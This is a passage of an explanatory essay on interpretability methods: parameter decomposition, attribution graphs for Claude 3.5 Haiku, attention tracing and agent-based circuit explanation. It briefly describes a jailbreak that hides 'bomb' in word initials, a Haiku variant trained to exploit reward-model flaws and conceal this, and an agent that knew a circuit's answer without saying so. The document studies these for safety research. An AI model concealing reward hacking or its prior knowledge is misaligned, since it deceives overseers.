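Bushnaq and colleagues look for better-defined units by decomposing the model's parameters instead of its activations. The parameters, or weights, are fixed after training and determine the model's computation. Earlier versions of the method, including the one in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), handled only small models. The 2026 version decomposes all of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters except the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

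It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces and a small remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece measures how far the incoming activations extend along one direction, v, and writes a proportional amount along another, u. A separate network predicts how important each piece is on each token, from 0 to 1. Training aims to make as few pieces important as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same whenever the unimportant ones are turned down or off. It tries many combinations, some random and others found by searching for the ones that change the output most.

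This test discourages splitting. Suppose training divided one mechanism into ten narrow copies and marked only one as important on each input. The test could leave the other nine on, and together they would distort the output. The method found 6,500 to 7,000 active pieces whether the researchers gave it half or four times as many slots as in their main run. They compared it with transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. The number of active transcoder entries rose roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

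A decomposition can produce the same number of pieces in each run even if the pieces themselves differ. The researchers repeated the decomposition with different seeds and measured the average similarity between each direction and its closest match in the other run.

| Method | Trained to reproduce | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders for single layers | Each layer's output | 0.81 |
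| Transcoders that span layers | Each layer's output | 0.61 |
| Parameter pieces, directions read (v) | The model's output | 0.52 |
| Parameter pieces, directions written (u) | The model's output | 0.48 |
| Transcoders for single layers | The model's output | 0.44 |
| Transcoders that span layers | The model's output | 0.35 |

Untrained pieces scored about 0.13, so the runs agreed far more than they would by chance, but less than transcoders trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition. Networks may learn well partly because many different settings of their weights work, and there may similarly be a range of equally faithful ways to divide up the weights. Some pieces also seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, so not all of them are atomic.

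Decompositions agreed better on a much narrower problem. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decomposed only the parts of the same model that complete "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", two common lines of Python code. Runs with two different seeds gave strongly similar pieces. When they decomposed both prompts together, they found 77 pieces, 69 of which closely matched pieces found by decomposing each prompt separately. In a 12-layer model, they swapped the output directions of two pairs of pieces, and the model then completed each line with the other's abbreviation while behaving almost normally on other text.

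That is impressive evidence that the pieces do what the researchers think they do. But the targeted method puts everything that the chosen prompts don't use into one unexplained remainder, so it helps explain particular behaviors rather than list every piece. It may also miss redundant mechanisms, because a few of them can be enough to reproduce the output.

Of the three replies, parameter decomposition comes closest to supporting universal claims, and it doesn't need a unique list to do so. If no combination of the pieces marked unimportant on an input could affect the output, an auditor could safely ignore those pieces on that input, whichever valid decomposition the auditor had. But with the current method, combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can change the output drastically. When the search for such combinations ran for 20 steps, the model's output probabilities moved by 0.83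 on a scale where 0 means no change. After 320 steps, they moved by 40.2.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete resistance would be too strict, because a long enough search can exploit faint interference that never matters in practice. They don't know how much resistance is enough. In a May 2026 post, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), they called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". But the largest language model in either study is about the size of GPT-2 small.

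## Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku: about a quarter of prompts

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on how a commercial language model handles individual prompts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on a research model with 18 layers. The method starts from a prompt and doesn't require a guess about the mechanism, whereas Wang and colleagues had earlier started from one behavior of GPT-2 small and searched for the attention heads behind it. In the second paper, Lindsey and colleagues apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024, and report satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts.

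For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features caused which others and finally the output.

### Replacing neurons with features

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activations at one point, but not how the model computes the activations at the next. The main difficulty is the MLPs, whose nonlinear neurons make the effect of one feature on a later one depend on what else is active. A transcoder addresses this by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a sparse set of features in place of the neurons.

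Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If xₖ is the residual stream at layer k and ŷₖ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP, then

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ), ŷₖ = D₁ₖa₁ + D₂ₖa₂ + … + Dₖₖaₖ

Here aₖ contains the strengths of the features that read at layer k, Eₖ is their encoder, and Dⱼₖ is the decoder from features in layer j to the output of layer k. JumpReLU replaces numbers below a threshold with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training works much as it does for a sparse autoencoder, with the squared errors summed over all layers.

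The graphs are simpler because each feature in a cross-layer transcoder can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven in which Copenhagen features only activated more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it omits real steps if the original model builds up its representation of Copenhagen layer by layer.

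The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%. The best transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token, and an error of about 11.5%.

Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder's features gives a replacement model, which the researchers can run on its own. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the obvious ones. An error in one layer could also throw off all the later layers. But the 50% doesn't measure behavioral coverage, because a replacement model can give the right token through features that nobody understands. The result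 also doesn't apply to Haiku, whose transcoder was less accurate.

### Tracing a single prompt

Since errors build up across layers, the researchers trace a corrected version of the replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. It differs from the uncorrected one in three ways:

- It keeps the attention patterns from the original model's run on that prompt, meaning how strongly each position attends to each earlier one.
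- It keeps the factors by which the original model rescaled its activations.
- At every layer and token, it adds back the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder missed.

This "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the transcoder is good. Even a transcoder with no useful features would match, because the corrections would contain the MLPs' entire output.

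The graph has a node for each token in the prompt, each active feature, each correction and each likely next token. The correction nodes, called error nodes, affect other nodes but have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

With attention patterns and scaling factors fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is linear. If feature s has strength aₛ and its connection to feature t has weight wₛₜ, the edge between them is

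Aₛₜ = aₛwₛₜ

The weight combines every route from s to t through the residual stream and the attention heads, except routes that pass through other features. The weights of all the edges into t add up to its input before the threshold is applied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature gets 2.0 from Texas features, 1.5 from features that promote state capitals and 0.5 from error nodes. Its input is then 4.0, and the one-eighth that comes from error nodes is unexplained.

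Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to add up to 1, which gives a matrix N. The influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is then

N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

The default threshold keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence on the output, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes. For a prompt about the invented "International Advanced Security Group", a 95% threshold left 236 nodes, while the default left 55.

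Many pruned graphs are larger than that, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A researcher reads examples of text on which each feature is active, labels the feature, and groups features with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, in a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts or capitalizations. The model was completing an acronym, so only the word's first letter mattered, and the researchers grouped the three features into one supernode. They tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method could produce all the groups they needed.

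Finally, they test the graph by changing features in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge some weaknesses in these tests. The direct effect of one feature on the next will nearly always agree with the graph, because both calculations use the same weights, so only effects further along really test it. Setting a feature to zero often wasn't enough to change the model's answer, and the researchers had to push it to a negative multiple of its original strength. They also typically tried the intervention at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. A successful test therefore supports the general direction of influence in the graph but provides little evidence about the exact size of that influence.

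### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin" with 98% probability. It could have memorized a similar sentence, or it could first identify the state as Texas and then find its capital.

The graph contains both kinds of route. On the main route, features for Dallas, helped by features for the word "state", activate features related to Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas and capital-naming features then raise the score of "Austin", both directly and through features that promote that particular word. A shortcut also runs directly from Dallas to "Austin".

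Some of the groups are broad. The "capital" group includes a feature that responds to words for capital cities in several languages. The features in the Texas group represent the state only collectively. One of them, for example, responds to law and government in Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before testing them. They then inhibited one group at a time by setting it to −2 times its original strength:

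| Group inhibited | Effect on the next word |
|---|---|
| Dallas | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33% |
| Texas | No clear answer, with Austin at 6% |
| Capital | Texas 66% |
| Say a capital | Texas 76% |
| State | Austin 91% |

Most of these results fit the graph well. Without the Dallas features, the model still named a state capital but could no longer pick the right one. Without the capital-naming features, it often named the state instead. Inhibiting the "state" features hardly changed the answer, so they seem to matter much less than the others.

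For the most convincing test, the researchers ran similar prompts about other cities, such as "the state containing Oakland", and found the features for the place each city belongs to. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated those for another place.

| Features activated | Answer | Probability | Strength multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Sacramento | 97% | 2 |
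| Georgia | Atlanta | 78% | 2 |
| British Columbia | Victoria | 92% | 8 |
| China | Beijing | 66% | 8 |
| Byzantine Empire | Constantinople | 93% | 8 |

Later parts of the model must use the Texas features as an intermediate result, and can also use features for other places, because a memorized sentence about Dallas could not explain these answers. The intervention had to be much stronger for places that aren't US states, which suggests that their features fit less naturally into this mechanism.

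The explanation is still incomplete. It shows that Texas and "capital" together lead to "Austin", but not how the model stores that fact. It also treats the attention patterns as given, so it doesn't show why the model moved information about Dallas to the end of the sentence.

### Completeness and replacement scores

*Circuit Tracing* defines two scores for how much of a graph runs through features rather than errors. The graph completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, averaged over all nodes, with more influential nodes counting for more. For the "say Austin" feature in the invented example, this share is 0.875. The graph replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to an error node.

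For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the scores before pruning were:

| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| One per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost the same, but the replacement scores are far apart, probably because the paths differ in length. If 80% of the input at every step comes from features or tokens, 64% of the influence can still be traced after two steps backward, but only 41% after four. Cross-layer transcoders give shorter paths, so there are fewer steps at which influence can be lost. On 260 test prompts, switching to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change. Adding features also helped a lot, with diminishing returns.

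Neither score measures understanding. A feature counts fully even if nobody knows what it represents, and leaving the fixed attention patterns unexplained doesn't lower either score.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked whether the graphs describe the original model. They ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence calculated from the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean a perfect match between the two rankings. In a broader test, they disturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for a feature's effects over the next few layers than for those much later in the model.

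Reading a graph also takes time. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained researcher can sometimes spot the main mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting all the follow-up tests. In its summary of the research, Anthropic says the work takes a few hours. This is much faster than starting a new research project for each behavior, but still too slow for a large random sample. At two hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one person about a year.

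### What "about a quarter" counted

The researchers chose the prompts themselves and don't report how many they tried or how they chose them, so readers can't calculate a margin of error or repeat the count. The published case studies are all successes, which the researchers selected because they showed something noteworthy. They cover subjects such as arithmetic, rhyming poetry, medical diagnosis, refusals of harmful requests and whether the model uses the same circuits in different languages.

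"Satisfying" had no numerical threshold either. Lindsey and colleagues describe the highlighted examples as cases in which they "managed to learn something interesting", and the failures as cases in which they couldn't reach a satisfactory description of the mechanism. The standard was whether experienced researchers felt they had learned something, so a graph with low scores could in principle meet it.

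The poetry study is a good example of what satisfied the researchers. Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. This surprised the researchers, who had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. To test the finding, they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and Haiku wrote "a powerful habit" instead.

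The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have lacked the right features for the others, or Haiku may not always plan its rhymes. They couldn't tell which had happened. A coverage figure depends on the answer, because only missing features would count as a failure of the explanation.

An explanation can also satisfy people and be partly wrong. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features track the approximate size of the sum while others compute its last digit. Suppressing the features for a final 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had kept the approximate size but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, which doesn't fit the same pattern. The researchers could check each addition feature against all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and they found many mistakes in the labels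 they had based on text examples. For example, they had labeled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it was for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Ameisen and colleagues point out that such mistakes must be much worse for features related to refusals, which can't be checked completely.

Having people judge the results may be reasonable. Ameisen and colleagues argue that an explanation's quality is hard to reduce to one number, and high scores on their own measures would not guarantee a useful account. But without a written standard, another team can't check whether it would have counted the same quarter of prompts.

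### Why the other prompts failed

The two papers give several reasons for the failures, most of which follow directly from how the method works.

Attention is probably the most important gap. The graphs show what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved it. For example, in the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the obvious next word is "Sally". Haiku's graph contains an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but nothing about the repeated word "Aunt", which is why the model chose "Sally". Researchers had already used induction heads to explain this in small models, so the newer method is a step backward in this respect. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, the graph shows that Haiku answers B because of information at option B, but not how it recognized 1945 as the right year.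 Ameisen and colleagues suspect that attention is central to a wide variety of prompts, and later methods try to trace it.

Error nodes can also hide the mechanism completely. In one test, the researchers asked Haiku for a program to search files for passwords, but scrambled the letters and capitals in the request, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the features behind the refusal to their source. The transcoder's training data contained little text like this. Obscure people and topics cause the same problem, which is expected because the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries usually lacked features for rare concepts.

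Other explanations depend on inactive features, which the graphs normally leave out. Haiku seems to treat a question as one it can't answer unless features for familiar names suppress that default. The researchers found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin". Without a well-chosen comparison, they would have had to search tens of millions of inactive features.

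This makes it hard to explain why a model fails to refuse a harmful request. In one jailbreak, a user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of other words. Haiku spelled the word out and began to give instructions before stopping. The graph didn't show why it hadn't refused as soon as the word appeared. The researchers guessed that Haiku had not yet connected the word with the request to make one. When they strongly activated a "make a bomb" feature at that point, Haiku could refuse immediately. That supports their guess, but they had to come up with it themselves, and one of the method's main attractions is avoiding such guesswork.

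The researchers had not scaled the method beyond prompts of about a hundred tokens, roughly a short paragraph, so they could not have traced Haiku's answer to a question about a two-page contract. Long answers are also difficult, because each graph explains one output token, and an argument that runs over several paragraphs may not depend on any single token. Tokens that take the model many internal steps to reach are harder to trace too, because the trace loses information at each step.

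The graphs' complexity is a problem even for short prompts. In a graph for an addition problem, many features represent only that the prompt involves numbers, or make the model more likely to output a number. The model needs these features, but they make it harder for a reader to see how it chose the right number. For longer or more complicated prompts, Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs can be impossible to understand.

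Feature splitting adds to the work of interpreting a graph. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but found none. Features were also more specific in larger transcoders. A supernode can group such features for one prompt, but another prompt may activate a different set, which makes it hard to tell whether both prompts use the same mechanism.

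That is one reason it is hard to get from a graph of one prompt to a general account of the model. The transcoder gives a fixed weight between any two features, and in principle these weights could describe circuits that apply to all prompts, but many of the largest ones are misleading. Two features can have a large weight between them that never affects anything because they are never active together. In the 18-layer model, a feature that promotes the names of games had some of its strongest connections with features for unrelated subjects, including car design and peptides. Addition was again an exception. When the researchers included only features active on addition problems, most of the connections made sense. For example, features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both led to features for numbers ending in 5.

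A graph can also be wrong about the original model. One graph implied that activating a feature for unknown names would make Haiku decline to answer, but it didn't. Lindsey and colleagues say such contradictions were uncommon in their case studies.

Neither paper reports how many prompts failed for each reason. A method that traces attention might raise the success rate a lot if attention caused most of the failures, but fixing any one problem would help much less if most failed prompts had several of them at once.

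### Prompts, behaviors and computation

A success rate of a quarter on chosen prompts doesn't mean that researchers can explain a quarter of Haiku's behaviors. Suppose they tried 40 prompts that tested 25 behaviors, with 16 prompts about capital cities and one for each of the other 24 behaviors. Ten successes would be a quarter of the prompts. If eight of those were on capital prompts, the researchers would have explained at most three behaviors, or 12%. If none were, they would have explained up to ten, or 40%.

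Even these percentages overstate how much has been explained, because they count a whole behavior as explained when one prompt has been. Lindsey and colleagues claim only that their examples show a mechanism exists in a particular case. They suspect, but can't guarantee, that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere.

The figure doesn't describe everyday use of the model either. Coverage there was probably below a quarter, if only because the method can't handle long prompts. For example, if 60% of users' prompts were too long, and a quarter of the rest gave satisfying results, coverage would be 10%.

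Lindsey and colleagues explained an even smaller share of the model's computation. They write that even in the successful cases, the discoveries they highlight "only capture a small fraction of the mechanisms of the model". Some of the missing computation is in the error nodes and the unexplained attention patterns. Pruning removes more, and the simplified diagrams leave out much of what remains. Nobody has measured how much is missing in total. If a typical successful account covered 20% of the computation behind its prompt, and the researchers learned nothing from the failures, they would have explained about 5% of the computation across all the prompts they tried.

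Explaining a prompt also differs from explaining the model's reply. The Dallas graph covers one word, which was the entire answer. A 200-token reply would need 200 graphs, which would take 200 to 400 hours to read at the researchers' usual speed. Many of those graphs would be dull or nearly identical, but someone looking for a hidden mechanism wouldn't know in advance which ones to skip.

The graphs can still reveal something important. Anthropic had trained a version of Haiku to exploit known flaws in a reward model, a system that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represents those flaws. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one when they presented the same text without the conversation format. Suppressing it and related features made the unwanted behavior much less common. But they already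 knew about the hidden goal, so this was easier than finding an unknown one.

Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about relying on the method for safety. They think the method would very likely miss important computations, so finding no problem in a model would be only weak evidence that the model is safe.

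## Attempts to explain the remaining prompts

Since March 2025, researchers have worked on two problems that limited Lindsey and colleagues. Their attribution graphs took attention patterns as given, and people needed hours to read each graph. Explaining the attention patterns could turn failed prompts into successes. Reducing the reading time mostly lets researchers try more prompts, and would raise the success rate only where a graph was too complicated for a person to read.

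### Why a head attends where it does

For each position in the text, an attention head computes a score for that position and every earlier one. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Let x be the residual stream at the position that receives information, called the query, and y the residual stream at a position the information might come from, called the key. Leaving aside how models encode position, the score is

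s = xᵀWy

where training fixes the matrix W. The formula is bilinear, so if x is a sum of several parts, the score is the sum of the parts' scores, and the same is true of y.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used this property to explain scores in terms of features. A sparse autoencoder writes x as a sum of feature directions fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and y as a similar sum with strengths cⱼ. Multiplying out gives

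s = Σ aᵢcⱼ(fᵢᵀWfⱼ) + terms for constants and reconstruction errors

The sum has one term for each pair of a query feature and a key feature. If 200 features are active at each position, there are 40,000 terms, so the researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

How much a head attends to a position depends on how that position's score compares with the others, because softmax turns the scores into weights. Scores of 3 and 1 at two positions give weights of 88% and 12%, and so do scores of 8 and 6. To explain why a head attends to one word, a researcher may therefore have to explain why the scores for other words are low. Kamath and colleagues can look for such effects by hand but have no automatic way to find them.

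The researchers also need to know which heads carried the information along each edge of the graph. In a transcoder graph, two connected features can be many layers apart, and the number of routes between them grows exponentially with the distance. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, there are 13⁵ (about 370,000) routes through five layers. The researchers avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and they can calculate each head's contribution. However, effects through the MLPs are then no longer linear, a problem transcoders had solved, so an explanation may be harder to interpret or may apply only to the prompt being studied.

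For example, the method clarified the passage about Aunt Sally, where the earlier graph showed only that Haiku copied the name from its first appearance. At the first "Sally", some heads bring in information from the preceding "Aunt", because features for first names on the query side match features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side. "Sally" then has an active feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. At the second "Aunt", other heads give high scores to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it.

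To test this, the researchers took the heads that contributed most, roughly 3–10% of the total, and suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features only where those heads compute their scores. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The researchers suspect they had to change so many heads because other heads compensate, much as backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Their account leaves out position, so it wouldn't explain how Haiku chooses the more recent name in a passage about two aunts.

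Sometimes the important difference is which heads carry the information. Haiku answers "Yes" when a user asks whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when the question says red. One group of heads attends from the color to "banana" when the two match, and another does so when they don't. The researchers had expected Haiku to work out the color of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Similar features on "banana" feed both groups of heads, so the older graphs, which add all the heads together, couldn't separate the two cases. Adding a red feature and suppressing a yellow one in the query changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

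Kamath and colleagues present these results as case studies and give no success rate, so it is unclear from them how many of the failed prompts the method would explain.

### How a harmful framing changes Haiku's answers

The earlier graphs had also failed to explain the multiple-choice question about World War II. Kamath and colleagues found that certain heads attend to the correct option because a "correct answer" feature is active there, and attend more strongly when other features indicate that the model must choose an option. They could change Haiku's choice by suppressing that feature on the correct option and adding it to a wrong one. But error nodes hid much of what activates the "correct answer" feature, so the explanation does not cover how Haiku recognizes the date.

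Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used this mechanism to study how Haiku responds when a user seems to want an answer for a harmful purpose. They paired each of 129 two-option questions with a statement of harmful intent. Haiku answered every question correctly without the statements, but only 62 (48.1%) with them. That is about the score expected from guessing, whereas a model that always withheld the right answer by choosing the wrong one would score zero.

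The researchers found that the framing usually doesn't change what Haiku treats as true, since the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases. But the heads no longer attended reliably to that option, which counts against the explanation that they still select the right answer and a later part of the model reverses it.

The interference came from a feature that Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect", which is normally active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. In the heads that select answers, this feature on the query side combined with harm-detection features on the key side to lower the attention score. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The "refuse and redirect" feature had almost no direct interaction with the "correct answer" feature, so the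 usual signal for the right option remained, but a negative signal competed with it.

Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, or about 120 correct answers. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention. The 93% somewhat overstates the intervention's effect, because Haiku answered 62 questions correctly without it. The harmful statements caused 67 errors, and if the intervention caused no new ones, it corrected about 58 of them, or 87%.

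This account explains a difference between two sets of prompts. It is more general than a graph of one prompt, and it identifies a cause whose removal reversed most of the effect, but it covers much less of the computation than a full circuit would. Goel and colleagues didn't run the test that Wang and colleagues ran for indirect objects, which removes everything outside the proposed mechanism, so the 93% doesn't measure faithfulness. It also doesn't estimate coverage in everyday use, because the researchers built the questions to produce one behavior.

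The researchers don't fully explain what activates the refusal feature, or why the model still answered about nine questions incorrectly. The role of harm detection is also unclear. If harm features on the right option drive attention away from it, suppressing them should restore the correct answer, but this didn't work consistently. Adding harm detection to the wrong option worked better and raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that harm detection may be spread over many features and layers. They also found that reconstruction errors interact with the refusal feature in ways they haven't characterized.

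The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements. Later training may have created the mechanism or extended an existing one to new situations. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary, like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

### What other groups found

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make attribution graphs with the open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). They can also make them on the website Neuronpedia without installing anything. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published a joint assessment on Neuronpedia, which opens with an essay by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. According to the assessment, several groups had reimplemented the method and reproduced many of the original findings. Their graphs generally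 made sense, but some parts were missing and others couldn't be interpreted. The small models they studied often had less interesting mechanisms than Haiku.

The joint assessment also reports that transcoders can break up the geometry of a model's representations. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition don't seem to recover this structure. They contain features that resemble lookup table entries, each for particular combinations of numbers. A transcoder could therefore match the model's output on every prompt and still misrepresent how the model organizes numbers. As with Haiku, error nodes blocked the important paths in many graphs.

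Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* compared the results of circuit tracing with an account published in 2023 of how GPT-2 judges whether one number is greater than another. Goodfire's transcoder had relevant, interpretable features, including unexpected ones for whether a number is odd or even, but the mechanism differed in some ways from the published one. The difference may come from how the transcoder divides up the computation.

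Improving one measure of a transcoder can make another worse. In one experiment from the joint assessment, researchers trained GPT-2 transcoders further to make the replacement model's predictions match the original's more closely. The difference between the predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, where 0 is a perfect match, but the graphs' replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705.

Open-source graphs have since begun to include attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced such graphs for the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. They use a method from the research group OpenMOSS that replaces both the attention layers and the MLPs with simpler units. He, Wang and colleagues designed the attention units so that people could understand each one separately, in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with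 Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2026). A user can select a unit and see which pairs of features explain where it attends.

### Grouping features automatically

Much of the work of reading a graph consists of labeling features and grouping the related ones. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, automate this step. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method works as follows:

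1. A language model picks out the main concepts, such as Texas and "capital", and writes four or five new prompts about them.
2. A program measures how strongly each feature in the graph responds to each word of the new prompts.
3. Fixed rules give each feature one of four roles. It may detect a single word, detect several related words, respond to a relationship across the prompt, or promote a particular next word.
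4. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

The extra prompts help correct misleading labels. One feature was active on "is" in the original prompt, so it seemed to detect that word. On the new prompts it was active on various short words just before "capital", so the rules labeled it as a feature that promotes "capital".

The researchers used Google's Gemma 2 2B, whose graph for the Dallas prompt had 1,182 features. They compared the automatic grouping with one a person had made on Neuronpedia.

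| Grouping of the Dallas graph | Features | Supernodes | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Human | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

These scores count every ungrouped feature as unexplained, so they are stricter than the scores for a whole graph. They also tend to rise as a grouping includes more features, whether or not the labels are right. The automatic grouping has about 22 times as many features as the human one, which alone may explain its higher scores.

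Birardi and Paulo tested the labels more directly by suppressing the groups for one state, amplifying those for another, and checking whether the model named the second state's capital. When Texas was the second state, swaps with the automatic groups succeeded for 40 of the other 49 states, and swaps with the human groups succeeded for 38. Swaps with random features never succeeded. The swaps with human groups still used automatic groups for the state being replaced, because nobody had labeled those graphs by hand.

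They then tried the automatic groups on every pair of states and on three other subjects.

| What the model had to name | Pairs | Successful swaps | With random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state's capital | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| The author of a book, given a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| The founder of a company, given a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| A painter's first name, given a painting | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

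The labels clearly identify features that influence the answer, but the success rates are somewhat inflated. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups and counted the best result, and after a failure they searched for a better strength. They also made several attempts with the random features and searched over strengths for them.

The process takes 14 to 24 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about two hours for an experienced person. So far it has worked only on short English questions with two factual steps. It also starts from graphs that treat attention as fixed, so it can't supply the missing explanation for a prompt like the one about Aunt Sally.

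### Language-model agents as explainers

An AI agent could take over more of the work by proposing what a component does and running experiments to check. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested this on 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. The transformers' circuits have 163 components in total, and the programs show what each one does.

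One transformer calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input c, x, a, it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. The agent receives the list of components and a few examples of inputs and outputs. It examines one component at a time, forms a hypothesis and writes code to test it, trying at most three hypotheses per component. It then assigns each component one of five role labels, describes what the component does and infers the overall task.

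| Model running the agent | Correct role labels | Description score (0 to 1) | Tasks identified | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

Two language models graded the descriptions and tasks, and the researchers kept the lower grade. The role labels are easier to guess than they seem, since an agent that always chose the most common one would be right 44% of the time.

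The three strongest models usually formed reasonable hypotheses but often failed to test them properly. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests in a sample that people checked, but almost half of its code failed. It correctly identified 63% of tasks with testing and 60% without, so its score depended little on testing. When the researchers gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, 31 of the tasks without the fixed procedure, it changed the model's internals to test its explanation in only 15. It still identified as many of the 31 tasks as the agent that followed the procedure.

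Khan and colleagues also tried a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, a normally trained model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of its ten components correctly and two partly correctly, while GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions in the main test, got seven wrong, often because it mistook a correlation with the answer for a cause. Success on small artificial circuits may therefore be a poor predictor of a model's reliability on real ones. Newer models would probably score higher, but they would need the same kind of check.

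Agents may also have the answer before running any experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 that matched human explanations fairly well on six circuit-analysis tasks from published research. But when the researchers asked Claude directly about the indirect-object circuit, it listed the heads' roles and exact positions. A reader could easily have missed that Claude already had this information, because it hadn't mentioned recognizing the task during the experiments and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper. For some other circuits, it could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

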